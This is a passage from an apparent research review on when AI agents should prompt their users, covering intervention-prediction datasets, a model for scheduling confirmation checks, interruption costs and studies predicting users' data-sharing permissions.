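By this formula, a model that never asks would score 0.68 (last row), more than one that catches the intervention but also asks three steps too soon. Guo and colleagues report a score of 0 for never asking, so their calculation must include a rule that is missing from the formula. The formula also treats a question one step before a takeover as a mistake (the row for step 5), even though the question might have made the takeover unnecessary.

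Gemma trained on CowCorpus had the highest reported score, 0.303. Claude 4 Sonnet, with no training on CowCorpus, scored 0.293, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.262 and GPT-4o 0.147, while asking at every step scored 0.151. The test had only 37 interventions, so Gemma's 0.01 lead over Claude means little. Claude's score fell to 0.164 when it reasoned before answering. Guo and colleagues suggest that people step in by intuition and that reasoning makes a model hesitate, but scores on such a small test could vary widely by chance.

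They also trained separate versions of LLaVA for three of the groups. Each version was the best predictor for its own group, except that the hands-on version did better than the takeover version on takeover users. The takeover group's data contained only 11 intervention steps, so there was little to learn from.

### The live study

For the live study, Guo and colleagues added the trained models to CowPilot to make PlowPilot, which prompts the user only when the model expects an intervention. They invited the original 20 participants back, and four came. Each did another 20 tasks and rated the agent from 1 to 7 on six aspects, including how much control they felt and whether the agent respected their preferences. PlowPilot's average rating was 26.5% higher than CowPilot's rating from the first round. Everyone had therefore used CowPilot before PlowPilot.

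The returning participants had practised with the agent and, if they repeated the standard tasks, knew where the answers were. They may also have been the people who had liked the agent most, which may explain some of the rise in average agreement that it saved time, from 4.05 to 5.25. Those figures probably compare all 20 original participants with the four who returned, because four whole-number ratings can't average 4.05 but 20 can.

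Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to predicting interventions, because the rest of the agent stayed the same. But they also report that users liked not having to watch every step, and an agent that prompted just as rarely at random moments would have given them the same relief. Without a comparison to such an agent, we can't tell from the ratings whether users liked PlowPilot because it asked at the right time or because it interrupted them less.

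### What an intervention can mean

PlowPilot prompts the user whenever it predicts an intervention. This assumes that users want the agent to ask wherever they would otherwise step in, but the participants' reasons only partly support that. A question about brands would have helped the person buying toothpaste. But when the agent kept repeating a useless click, the user needed it to try something else, and for a captcha the best response was to hand over the page. CowCorpus gives all three cases the same training label.

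An example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions, shows how misleading that label can be. A user asked an agent to update a README file, the text that introduces a software project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The request had been clear, so a question would only have delayed the work. The dataset stores such interruptions separately from agents' questions. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses these questions in a larger dataset that also distinguishes redirecting an agent from stopping it to get human help. A language model supplied most of the labels, and human checkers rejected 25.3% of its proposed interventions.

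*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on interruptions in which the user adds to, revises or withdraws the original request. If a user decides halfway through a booking to travel on Friday instead, the agent had no earlier reason to ask about the date.

Some interventions mean that the agent should have asked less. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) give the example of an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam. Only one such draft exists, but the agent asks which one the user means, and a person has to deal with a needless question. The researchers used such interventions as labels to find the signal inside small language models that leads the models to ask. Changing that signal turned 72–100% of needless questions into correct actions. A program generated these interventions using information about whether each request was ambiguous,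 and human annotators agreed closely with its labels. CowCorpus does not include this information, so its interventions are harder to interpret.

The log also doesn't show when the agent went wrong, because the user may have stepped in several steps after the mistake. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots learning three tasks, and tended to take over when a robot had stopped making progress. If the robot had asked for help at that point, the trouble would already have begun. Measured by how much each action helped the robot complete its task, the human's choice was also better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections.

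In CowCorpus, the cause of an intervention may be in an earlier session. Participants could attempt each task up to three times and chose one attempt to submit. Guo and colleagues note that people sometimes took over early in tasks they had already had to repeat. These users had seen how the agent fails and acted on that knowledge, so the intervention is partly a response to the outcome of an earlier attempt, which the dataset doesn't contain. A model trained on the submitted attempt therefore has no data on the failures that made the user cautious.

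People who step in are already watching, so a question at that moment would barely interrupt them. If they were away, the same question could hold up the task until they came back. Planned checkpoints have a similar problem, although the user at least knows when to expect them. An intervention shows that something was worth correcting for a person who was already paying attention, but not that it would have been worth calling them back for.

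### What silence can mean

Most steps in CowCorpus passed without an intervention, and training treats each one as a case where the agent was right to continue. But in CowPilot, no intervention means only that the user didn't object within five seconds. They may have approved of the step, been looking at another window or failed to see what was wrong. *MILE* (2025) describes two earlier robotics methods that make the same assumption, training a robot to copy its own actions whenever the human supervisor leaves it alone. It proposes instead to model how people decide to step in.

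People can miss errors even when checking is their whole task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They still handed in 43 of 71 such programs with the mistake in them, and in a log of these sessions the user would look satisfied each time. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

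Users who are inactive may still be paying attention. Participants who found the hidden mistake spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading the code. Recent experience also seems to matter. People caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The numbers are small, but they suggest that whether users intervene at a given step could depend on what the agent did a few minutes earlier.

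In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of deceptive web pages, people supervising an agent concentrated on its path and noticed less of the rest of the page. They wouldn't have objected when the agent missed an option that they hadn't seen either. Participants were also frustrated when the agent chose among several valid options without consulting them. Someone can be annoyed by such a choice without stepping in, and the log would then record consent.

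This matters most for the hands-off users, whom Guo and colleagues left out of training and testing because there were no interventions to predict. These users are some of the most useful people to test for a developer who wants to avoid needless prompts. If they were happy with the agent, every prompt to them would be a false alarm that the published scores don't count. But if they weren't watching, they may have needed prompts more than anyone else.

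A few extra questions could separate these cases. After a session, researchers could replay each intervention and a random sample of steps without one. They could then ask the user whether they had noticed a problem at the time, and whether they would have wanted a question, an approval prompt or nothing. Participants already explained their interventions after each task, so the main addition would be asking about the other steps.

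Even then, the answers would mostly concern low-stakes tasks. Of the tasks users chose themselves, 58% were searches for information and fewer than 5% involved shopping or booking services. The ten standard tasks were also mostly searches and comparisons. If the agent opens the wrong weather page, the user loses a few seconds and may find it easier to let the agent correct the mistake than to take over. The same user might stop the agent immediately if it were about to pay for the wrong flight, but CowCorpus has too few purchases to show whether they would.

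## How often to confirm during a long task

To step in as the CowCorpus participants did, people have to keep watching the agent. An agent could instead stop at planned points and ask the user to check its work, but someone has to choose those points. Suppose an agent plans a trip in 30 steps and picks the wrong dates at step 3. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 28 steps, because every later booking depends on the dates. Checking after every step would reduce that to one step, but the user would have to respond at least 30 times.

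Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the schedule of stops that takes the least time. At each stop, which they call a confirmation, the user checks steps the agent has already taken, unlike at an approval prompt.

### How people recover from an error

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the agent had wasted its time on something far from what they wanted. But another said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

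When a result looked wrong, participants usually skimmed the whole history, then went back to the first step and compared each screenshot with the agent's description. In one case the description gave the date as July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. Once participants found the first wrong step, they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. Zhou and colleagues call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 trials and correction in 33.

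In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings where the agent's choice was arguably not wrong, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. In two other trials, participants found small errors in a spreadsheet and fixed them by hand.

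The model simplifies the problem by assuming that every result is clearly right or wrong, that a check always reveals an error, and that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong.

### Where the model places the checks

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The model calculates the expected time T(i, j) from there to the end of the task. If the error rate and the times are the same for every step, the equation is:

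T(i, j) = c + (1 − q)^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ (1 − q)^(m−i−1) × q × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every possible first wrong step m, from i + 1 to j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Chance that the agent gets a step wrong |
| c | Time to check whether the work so far is right |
| d | Time to inspect one step when looking for the error |
| f | Time to tell the agent how to fix the error |
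| r | Time the agent takes to redo one step |
| V(k) | Shortest expected time from confirmed step k to the end |

The user always spends c on the check. If all the steps since the last check are right, the agent moves on from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects m − i steps, explains the fix and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. In the model, planning for the next check then restarts from step m − 1, since the redone steps can fail again.

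There is always a check after the last step, so the solver starts there and works backwards, for each earlier step choosing the next checkpoint that gives the lowest T. The correction time f doesn't affect the choice, because the agent has to repeat each step until it gets it right, which makes the expected number of corrections the same under every schedule.

A shortcut, simpler than Zhou and colleagues' own calculation, shows what determines the spacing. With a check every n steps, checking takes c/n per step. When errors are rare, diagnosing and redoing take about q(d + r)(n + 1)/2 per step, because a longer gap means more steps to inspect and repeat. The total is lowest when

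n ≈ √(2c / (q(d + r)))

If the agent makes a quarter as many errors, the checks should be about twice as far apart. They should also be further apart if each check takes longer, and closer together if repairs take longer. Zhou and colleagues' simulations showed effects in the same directions. In a simulated 16-step task, the number of checks fell rapidly once the agent got more than 80% of its steps right, and at 99% only the final check remained. When they made four consecutive steps less reliable than the rest, the solver put more checks among those steps.

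The error rate can also change as the agent works. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmark results and updating it after each success or failure. If an agent has got nine of ten steps right and then gets the next ten right, its estimated error rate falls from 10% to 5%. With the times used in the next example, the shortcut would then widen the gap between checks from 3.9 steps to 5.5. One participant described treating a new employee similarly, looking at intermediate work until they had earned some trust. However, an error the user misses would count as a success, and the next checks would be too far apart.

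### Three schedules for a ten-step task

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting each of ten steps wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of image editing, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. With these numbers, the shortcut gives a check about every √(20/1.3) = 3.9 steps, and the full equation gives checks after steps 4, 7 and 10.

On average, the agent makes 10 × 0.1/0.9 = 1.11 errors. If the user checks only at the end, there is one final check and another after each repair, or 2.11 checks in all. These take 21 seconds. An error at step 1 means redoing ten steps, an error at step 2 means redoing nine, and so on, which adds up to 55 steps. The agent makes an average of 0.111 errors at each step, so the redoing takes 55 × 0.111 × 10 = 61 seconds. The same method gives the other times, in seconds:

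| Checks | Checking | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 111 | 3 | 11 | 126 |
| After steps 4, 7 and 10 | 41 | 7 | 24 | 72 |
| Only at the end | 21 | 14 | 61 | 96 |

The first row doesn't quite add up because of rounding. The table assumes that the agent returns to the same checkpoint after each repair. Replanning the checks after each error, as the full model does, would reduce the middle total to 71 seconds. The first attempt at the ten steps adds another 100 seconds to every schedule.

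The middle schedule is the fastest, but the user spends 48 seconds checking and diagnosing under it, compared with 35 seconds if they check only at the end. Someone who can do other useful work while the agent repeats its steps might therefore be better off with a single final check.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule with checking only at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community, and each tried both schedules on three tasks. The agent was simulated, so its speed and mistakes were the same for both schedules.

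| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.64% |

Average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. People spent more time on checks in total but less on diagnosis, and the agent spent less time redoing steps. Each check was 38% shorter on average because people had fewer new steps to consider. The experiment set its schedule with a model that used a fixed checking time for each task. If shorter stretches of work are quicker to check, the best schedule may have more checks than the model's.

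How much time intermediate checks saved depended on where the error occurred. They reduced the total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the total time by 4.5%, because most of the extra checks had found nothing wrong.

The early savings partly reflect how the simulation handled mistakes. When a participant marked a step as wrong, the agent redid every step after it. That makes sense for a trip with the wrong dates. In the shopping task, though, the mistake was failing to replace an out-of-stock item, and a real shopper could add a replacement at the end. Redoing the rest of the list overstates the extra work caused by finding the mistake late.

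### A preferred schedule need not be the fastest

In a survey after all the trials, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred checking only at the end, and two had no preference. This finding is separate from the shorter completion time. 71% of participants agreed that the checks saved time, and 83% agreed that they helped prevent harmful errors.

Some of the benefits participants described would barely affect the total time. Diagnosis took only 9% of it, but participants emphasised how confusing it was to face a wrong result without knowing which step to look at. They might reasonably accept a slightly slower schedule to avoid that confusion.

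People can also prefer fewer checks than would save the most time. One participant wanted frequent checks for an elaborate task like planning a trip, but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. Many participants considered shopping trivial, although it had the highest error rate in the experiment and the largest percentage time saving. The participant may have been thinking about how serious a mistake would be, whereas the model includes only how often mistakes happen and how long they take to repair.

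The 81% figure also comes from people who had just seen an error in six of seven trials. The error-free trial used only one of the two schedules, so nobody compared them on tasks without errors. With the accuracy assumed in the experiment, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and in those the extra checks would only take up time. One error per run is close to the model's predicted average, so the time result is less affected than the preference. A more accurate agent would need fewer checks, and its users might come to prefer a single check at the end.

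Participants chose between only two schedules, so their answers don't show that they liked the model's exact checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues used simulations to compare those checkpoints with randomly placed ones. With the best number of random checks, the task took only slightly longer than with the model's schedule. The number of checks therefore seems to matter more than their exact positions. But the simulations used the model's assumptions about errors, so they can't show how its schedule would compare with random checks in ordinary use.

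### Measuring what an interruption costs

Zhou and colleagues estimated checking time from a pilot study with ten people who were there to supervise an agent, so the estimate doesn't include the effort of leaving other work. A ten-second check could delay someone in the middle of writing a report by much more than ten seconds.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations between customer-service agents and simulated users. When one conversation had more questions, the annotators found its questions more burdensome 90.8% of the time, but found the whole conversation more tiring only 62.5% of the time. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how tiring a conversation is.

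The researchers designed a score that reflects the content of the questions as well as their number. Each question adds one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if the answer is unnecessary or available elsewhere. When two conversations had the same number of questions, annotators who chose one as more tiring picked the one with the higher score 75.0% of the time. The word count of the questions predicted their choices little better than chance. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations and had no work of their own to return to, so their ratings may not match the burden on a real user.

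Ratings also don't show how much accuracy a user would give up to avoid a question. In the same study, limiting agents to three questions reduced the attention score by 36% and the task reward by 2.8 points out of 100. The limit is worthwhile for users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

Willingness to pay puts the burden in a familiar unit. In 2003, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked office workers how many dollars they would pay to avoid interruptions of different kinds, such as a phone call or a silent alert, at times when an interruption would be more or less disruptive. Their system estimated the user's current state from signals such as typing, conversation and calendar entries, and then calculated:

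expected cost = Σ P(state) × (cost of the interruption in that state)

For example, if an interruption costs one dollar when the user is busy and nothing otherwise, and there is a 70% chance that the user is busy, the expected cost is 70 cents. *Bayesphone* (2005) applied the same method to phone calls during meetings.

The checkpoint model could include the dollar amounts people say they would pay to avoid interruptions. If someone values an hour at $30 and would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption, each one is equivalent to losing an extra minute. In the ten-step example, this would raise c from 10 to 70 seconds and make a single check at the end the best schedule. However, people may not actually pay the amounts they state.

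To train their system, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people at work and had them watch the recordings and label how disruptive an interruption would have been at each moment. With five hours of recordings from each of two people, the two people's models identified the right level (low, medium or high) 73% and 64% of the time. Always guessing the person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. When the researchers tested each model on the other person, accuracy fell below that baseline, to 28% and 32%. The sample was very small, but *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, reports a study of phone users that also found large differences between people. A single average value of c would therefore suit many users badly.

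Watching recordings is slow, and people may not remember how absorbed they were. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004), a follow-up, collected judgements during the work itself. From time to time, a small window opened with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Over several weeks, four people supplied between 470 and 2,365 training cases each, and the resulting models predicted their answers with 70–87% accuracy. If someone ignored the window while using the computer or talking, the system recorded them as busy. Training on CowCorpus does almost the opposite, treating silence as approval of what the agent is doing. The participants found the prompts somewhat annoying, so collecting data this way adds to the burden being studied.

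In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer activity of 27 people for two weeks. After responding immediately to an email alert, people took about ten minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left, and then about 16 minutes more to resume what they had been doing. Interviews suggested that they were largely unaware of how long this took.

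Adding 26 minutes to every check would overstate the time lost, because people spent much of those 26 minutes on other email and other tasks, some of which they would have turned to anyway. An agent's question may also need only a short answer. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found in three experiments that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. The kind of work matters too. *Notification, Disruption, and Memory* (Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz, 2001) found that instant messages were especially disruptive during fast visual searches.

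Interruptions can look helpful if a study measures only completion time. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, cites research in which people finished interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort. Studies of interruptions should therefore measure both the delay and how people felt.

A further difficulty is that users are often waiting for the agent. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work, which they tended to find a waste of time. Eleven had switched to other work during a wait, but switching broke up their attention, and they couldn't predict when the agent would finish or need them. The checkpoint model counts every minute spent redoing work as a minute of the user's time. That is about right for people who watch the agent, but it overstates the time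 lost by people who can get something else done. Frequent checks also divide a long wait into pieces that may be too short for other work.

### Costs the model leaves out

Even with a good measure of interruption cost, the tenth check in the model would be just as reliable as the first. If approval fatigue sets in, extra checks take up time but catch fewer errors. A missed error also makes later diagnosis harder. In the model, everything before a successful check counts as correct, so when a problem appears later, the user starts looking after the step that caused it.

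The model also counts only time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake may cost money, embarrass the user or expose someone's private information. If an agent sends a colleague's medical details to the wrong person, redoing the step takes ten seconds but doesn't undo the harm to the colleague, who never agreed to the confirmation schedule. The user's preferences might not reflect that harm either.

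Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs to the redo term and requiring a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. If an action is irreversible, the agent would need to ask for approval before taking it, even if the fastest schedule has no check at that point. In the ten-step example, the first check comes after step 4, too late to stop an email sent at step 3.

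## Permission choices in imagined situations, with and without agent errors

Sharing personal data, like sending an email, can be irreversible. Once an agent gives a travel site a user's passport number, the user can't take it back, so the agent needs permission first. But booking a flight may require a name, date of birth, passport number and card number, and a prompt for each would soon become tedious. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explored whether an assistant could learn from a person's earlier permission choices and make later ones for them.

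The choices come from vignettes, which are short descriptions of imagined situations that participants read before saying what they would want. Vignettes let researchers ask about agents that few people have used, show many people the same situation, and include an agent's mistakes without exposing anyone's data. The answers are stated preferences, so they depend on how well people can predict their own reactions.

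### Training an imaginary assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and removed two for invalid responses. Participants earned $4.20 for about 18 minutes of work. On a website made for the study, they trained a futuristic personal assistant. In five questions they chose the tools and data that the assistant would need for a request. In another 20, the assistant wanted to share data with a tool, and they picked one of four answers:

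| Answer | This time | Next time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, always share | Share | Share without asking |
| Yes, but ask me next time | Share | Ask |
| No, but ask me next time | Withhold | Ask |
| No, never share | Withhold | Withhold without asking |

Each answer therefore records two judgements, one about the data and one about whether the assistant should ask again, whereas a plain "allow" or "deny" would record only the first.

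To write the vignettes, the researchers listed 21 tools and the data each one needs. A language model then wrote requests that a user might make, and three of the researchers removed redundant ones. Each participant saw a selection of the remaining 65 requests. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the tool didn't need. The paper's example of excessive collection is a travel tool that asks for a passport number for a domestic flight.

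Participants first answered questions about how important privacy was to them and what worried them about it. Earlier research had found that such questions make people more cautious. Wu and colleagues wanted this effect because they thought it would bring the answers closer to how people would train a real assistant. Every permission question also included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. Everyday permission prompts rarely include such a warning, so people may share more in ordinary use than they did here. The study had no comparison group that skipped the privacy questions and warnings, so the size of any difference is unknown.

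### Different answers for films and finances

The choices varied widely between the eight domains. The last column below combines the two answers that ask for another prompt.

| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask me next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
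| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

In more than half of the answers, participants chose to be prompted again, even though they were supposed to be training an assistant to decide for them. But extra prompts were no burden in the study, and someone who has to answer twenty on a busy afternoon might choose differently.

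A domain is also too broad to predict what someone will share. Within travel, people chose "always share" for 50.8% of the data that the weather tool requested but only 17.8% of the data involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. They often withheld sensitive data even when the tool needed it, refusing to share a child's name 65.1% of the time.

Participants also named the domains where they worried about privacy. Those who named travel chose "always share" there 20.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for all participants. But they also chose "never share" less often, at 3.8% compared with 10.5%. They chose to be asked again about 76% of the time. This suggests that people who worry about travel data want to decide case by case more than they want to keep the data private.

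Concerned participants chose "always share" about as often as participants overall in finance (22.4% versus 22.2%), and slightly more often than everyone else in entertainment. Developers therefore can't set permissions just by asking people how concerned they are. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine language models on data from Wu and colleagues' study and four others, and similarly found that people's stated privacy attitudes were often not the best guide to what they shared.

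### Requests for unnecessary data

The proportion of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% when the assistant asked only for necessary data to 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data. The proportion who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that people become less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes. *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, a Help Net Security news article about the study, attributes the change to "a protective instinct".

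But participants had 15 questions in which the assistant made no mistake and only five in which it did. With fewer questions, more people will happen never to choose a particular answer, even if the mistakes have no effect on them. If a person has the same 10% chance of choosing "always share" in every question, the chance of never choosing it is 0.9^15, or 21%, over 15 questions and 0.9^5, or 59%, over five.

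Real people differ from each other, which makes the effect smaller. If some always choose an answer and the rest never do, the number of questions doesn't matter at all. If everyone has the same p, it matters as much as it can. These two extremes give the range that one would expect if the mistakes changed nothing:

| Participants who never chose | In 15 questions without errors | Expected in 5 if errors had no effect | Observed in 5 questions with errors |
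|---|---|---|---|
| "Always share" | 17.2% | 17.2–55.6% | 25.6% |
| "Never share" | 32.0% | 32.0–68.4% | 21.2% |

The 25.6% is well within the expected range. The smaller number of questions could explain the whole increase, so the figure isn't evidence that errors made people less willing to choose "always share". Wu and colleagues also note that participants who granted automatic sharing did so about as often when the assistant made mistakes as when it didn't.

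People very probably refused more often when the assistant asked for data it didn't need. The proportion who never chose "never share" fell to 21.2%, although having fewer questions should have raised it. Each question could cover several pieces of data, so the unnecessary items gave people extra chances to refuse, but those extra chances can't easily explain the fall unless the five questions contained more data items than the other fifteen.

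That still doesn't show that they trusted the assistant less. Someone who refuses to give a passport number for a domestic flight may simply have noticed that the airline doesn't need it, and might share their name and travel dates as readily as before. People who had lost trust would be more reluctant to share necessary data too, but the published percentages don't separate necessary from unnecessary data.

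A better comparison would use two versions of each request, identical except that one includes an unnecessary item. Researchers could assign the versions at random and compare only the answers about the necessary data. They could then show everyone an ordinary request to find out whether any extra caution lasts. Wu and colleagues have released their data, so others could at least compare how often people refused each kind of item.

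### When people believe the agent needs the data

Some participants probably saw no mistake at all. Because they had also chosen which data a request needed, Wu and colleagues could compare what people believed with what they shared. The "shared" column adds the two "yes" answers:

| Tool needed the data | Participant thought so | Shared | Chose "always share" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 41.8% |
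| Yes | No | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| No | Yes | 78.4% | 30.2% |
| No | No | 37.6% | 16.6% |

When people wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it 78.4% of the time (the paper's text gives 78.2%). In 30.2% of cases, they told the assistant to keep sharing it without asking. An agent trained on these answers would learn that people are happy to share the data, although they might have refused if they had known the tool didn't need it. Asking "Do you think the tool needs this?" with each permission question would help identify such answers.

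In the last row, people shared over a third of the data that they had correctly judged unnecessary, so a mistaken belief can't explain why they shared it. Perhaps they didn't mind sharing it. Participants often shared the name of a workspace in a chat program when it wasn't needed, and such names are rarely secret.

Wu and colleagues define over-permissioning as sharing data that a tool doesn't need, and under-permissioning as withholding data that it does. By this standard, 97% of participants shared too much at least once, 91% withheld too much at least once, and nobody got every answer right. But the standard doesn't account for what the user wants. A parent may have a good reason to withhold a child's name, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a made-up name would sometimes work as well.

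Unnecessary details are also easy to overlook in an otherwise useful reply. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), 300 people drafted replies to messages and then compared their drafts with an agent's. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in their own drafts to 55.0% after the comparison, because many people preferred the agent's more revealing reply or considered both replies good. They weren't answering permission questions, but they similarly had to notice a detail that didn't belong.

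### Predicting the next answer

Commercial agents still leave many of these decisions to the user. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner tried five of them and found that four relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to give that approval in advance. Five of the 21 research systems they reviewed predict permissions from the context, such as the user's request, without having the user specify any. Wu and colleagues' predictor instead learns from past choices by the user and other people.

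It learns from other people's choices through collaborative filtering, a method common in film and shopping recommendations. Suppose Ana and Ben have both agreed to share their calendars and refused to share their bank details. If Ben has also refused to share his passport scan, the method predicts that Ana will refuse to share hers.

The program represents each person and each request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages the lists of people and requests that past answers connect, so people with similar answers end up with similar lists. To make a prediction, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results:

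score = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + …

Here u is the person's list and r is the request's list. If Ana's list is (0.9, 0.1) and the list for a calendar request is (0.8, 0.3), the score is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. For a passport scan with the list (0.2, 0.7), the score is 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would share the calendar and withhold the scan. Wu and colleagues set the actual threshold so that the program was as likely to share something the user wanted withheld as to withhold something the user wanted shared.

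Collaborative filtering can't make predictions about a type of data that nobody has answered questions about, so the researchers combined it with o3-mini, an OpenAI language model. The model received the person's past answers, age range, education, gender, and self-reported AI use and attitude to privacy. It also received predictions from collaborative filtering as extra examples, but only the most reliable ones, which covered 35.0% of requests. Adding the rest made the results worse.

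For the test, the researchers divided the questions into five parts, trained on four and predicted the answers in the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. They used only the 7,563 "always share" and "never share" answers from the 181 participants who had given such answers for at least five requests.

| Method | Accuracy on all decisions | Accuracy when confident | Decisions it was confident about |
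|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users' choices | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| The person's own history | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

People chose "always share" in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that always shared everything would be right 69.3% of the time. The combined predictor did better, at 85.1%, but without any of the person's past answers it was right only 66.9% of the time. Even then, it withheld most of the data that people wanted withheld, while a program that shared everything would withhold none of it.

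Past answers from one to four queries raised the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points to 77.7%, and the full history of four to 16 queries raised it to 85.1%. Without past answers, the predictor wrongly approved sharing 30.6% of the data that people never wanted to share. This fell to 25.4% with the short history and 15.2% with the full one. One query often covered several pieces of data, so even a short history could contain quite a few decisions. Still, a new user would probably not have to answer questions for long before the predictor became useful.

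### When the predictor should ask

The test excluded every answer that included "ask me next time", although these made up 55.5% of all answers about necessary data and are the clearest evidence of when people want a prompt. The predictor therefore learned to choose between sharing and withholding data, but not to recognise when the user wanted to decide. In real use it would face these requests too, and its training would not prevent it from confidently sharing data when the user wanted to be asked each time.

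The 94.4% accuracy on confident cases applies to only about one permission decision in nine. The predictor was tested on "always" and "never" decisions, which were about 44.5% of all decisions, and it was confident in 25.9% of those. For the other 74.1%, the published figures imply an accuracy of about 82%.

Predicting all four answers would cover the missing cases but would be harder. Flemings and Annavaram kept the original answer options when they tested language models on the five studies. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of people's answers on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the predictor's 66.9%, because the model had information on people's backgrounds and attitudes but none on their past decisions, and the other four studies used different scales.

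The cases in which the predictor is confident may also be the ones that matter least. It was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, on which people largely agreed. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time, and it withheld them in 87.5% of the cases where people wanted them shared. Wu and colleagues do not list its confidence for each type of data, but they suggest excluding types on which people disagree strongly. An assistant that followed this advice would spare its users many prompts about hobbies and fitness goals, but still ask about passports and card numbers. That seems reasonable, although users would still face the prompts that need the most thought.

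Some people would have to make more decisions than others because the predictor's accuracy varied by user. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It was right only 49.0% of the time for one person, who was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but not about shopping, finance or social life. Accuracy also counts wrong refusals and wrong disclosures equally, although a user can usually correct a wrong refusal by supplying the data later but can't undo a disclosure. Based on the published rates, the predictor wrongly withheld data about 776 times and wrongly shared it about 352 times.

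### A correct prediction of a bad choice

A prediction counts as correct if it matches the person's choice, even if that choice was a mistake. For example, if someone wrongly believes that a shop needs their date of birth and chooses "always share", the correct prediction is "always share".

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested what people thought of such choices on a second look. They asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to describe in their own words what they were comfortable sharing, and then to decide whether popular phone apps should get access to data such as their location or photos. A language model read each person's description, decided on the same requests and explained its decisions. Participants then rated some of the model's decisions.

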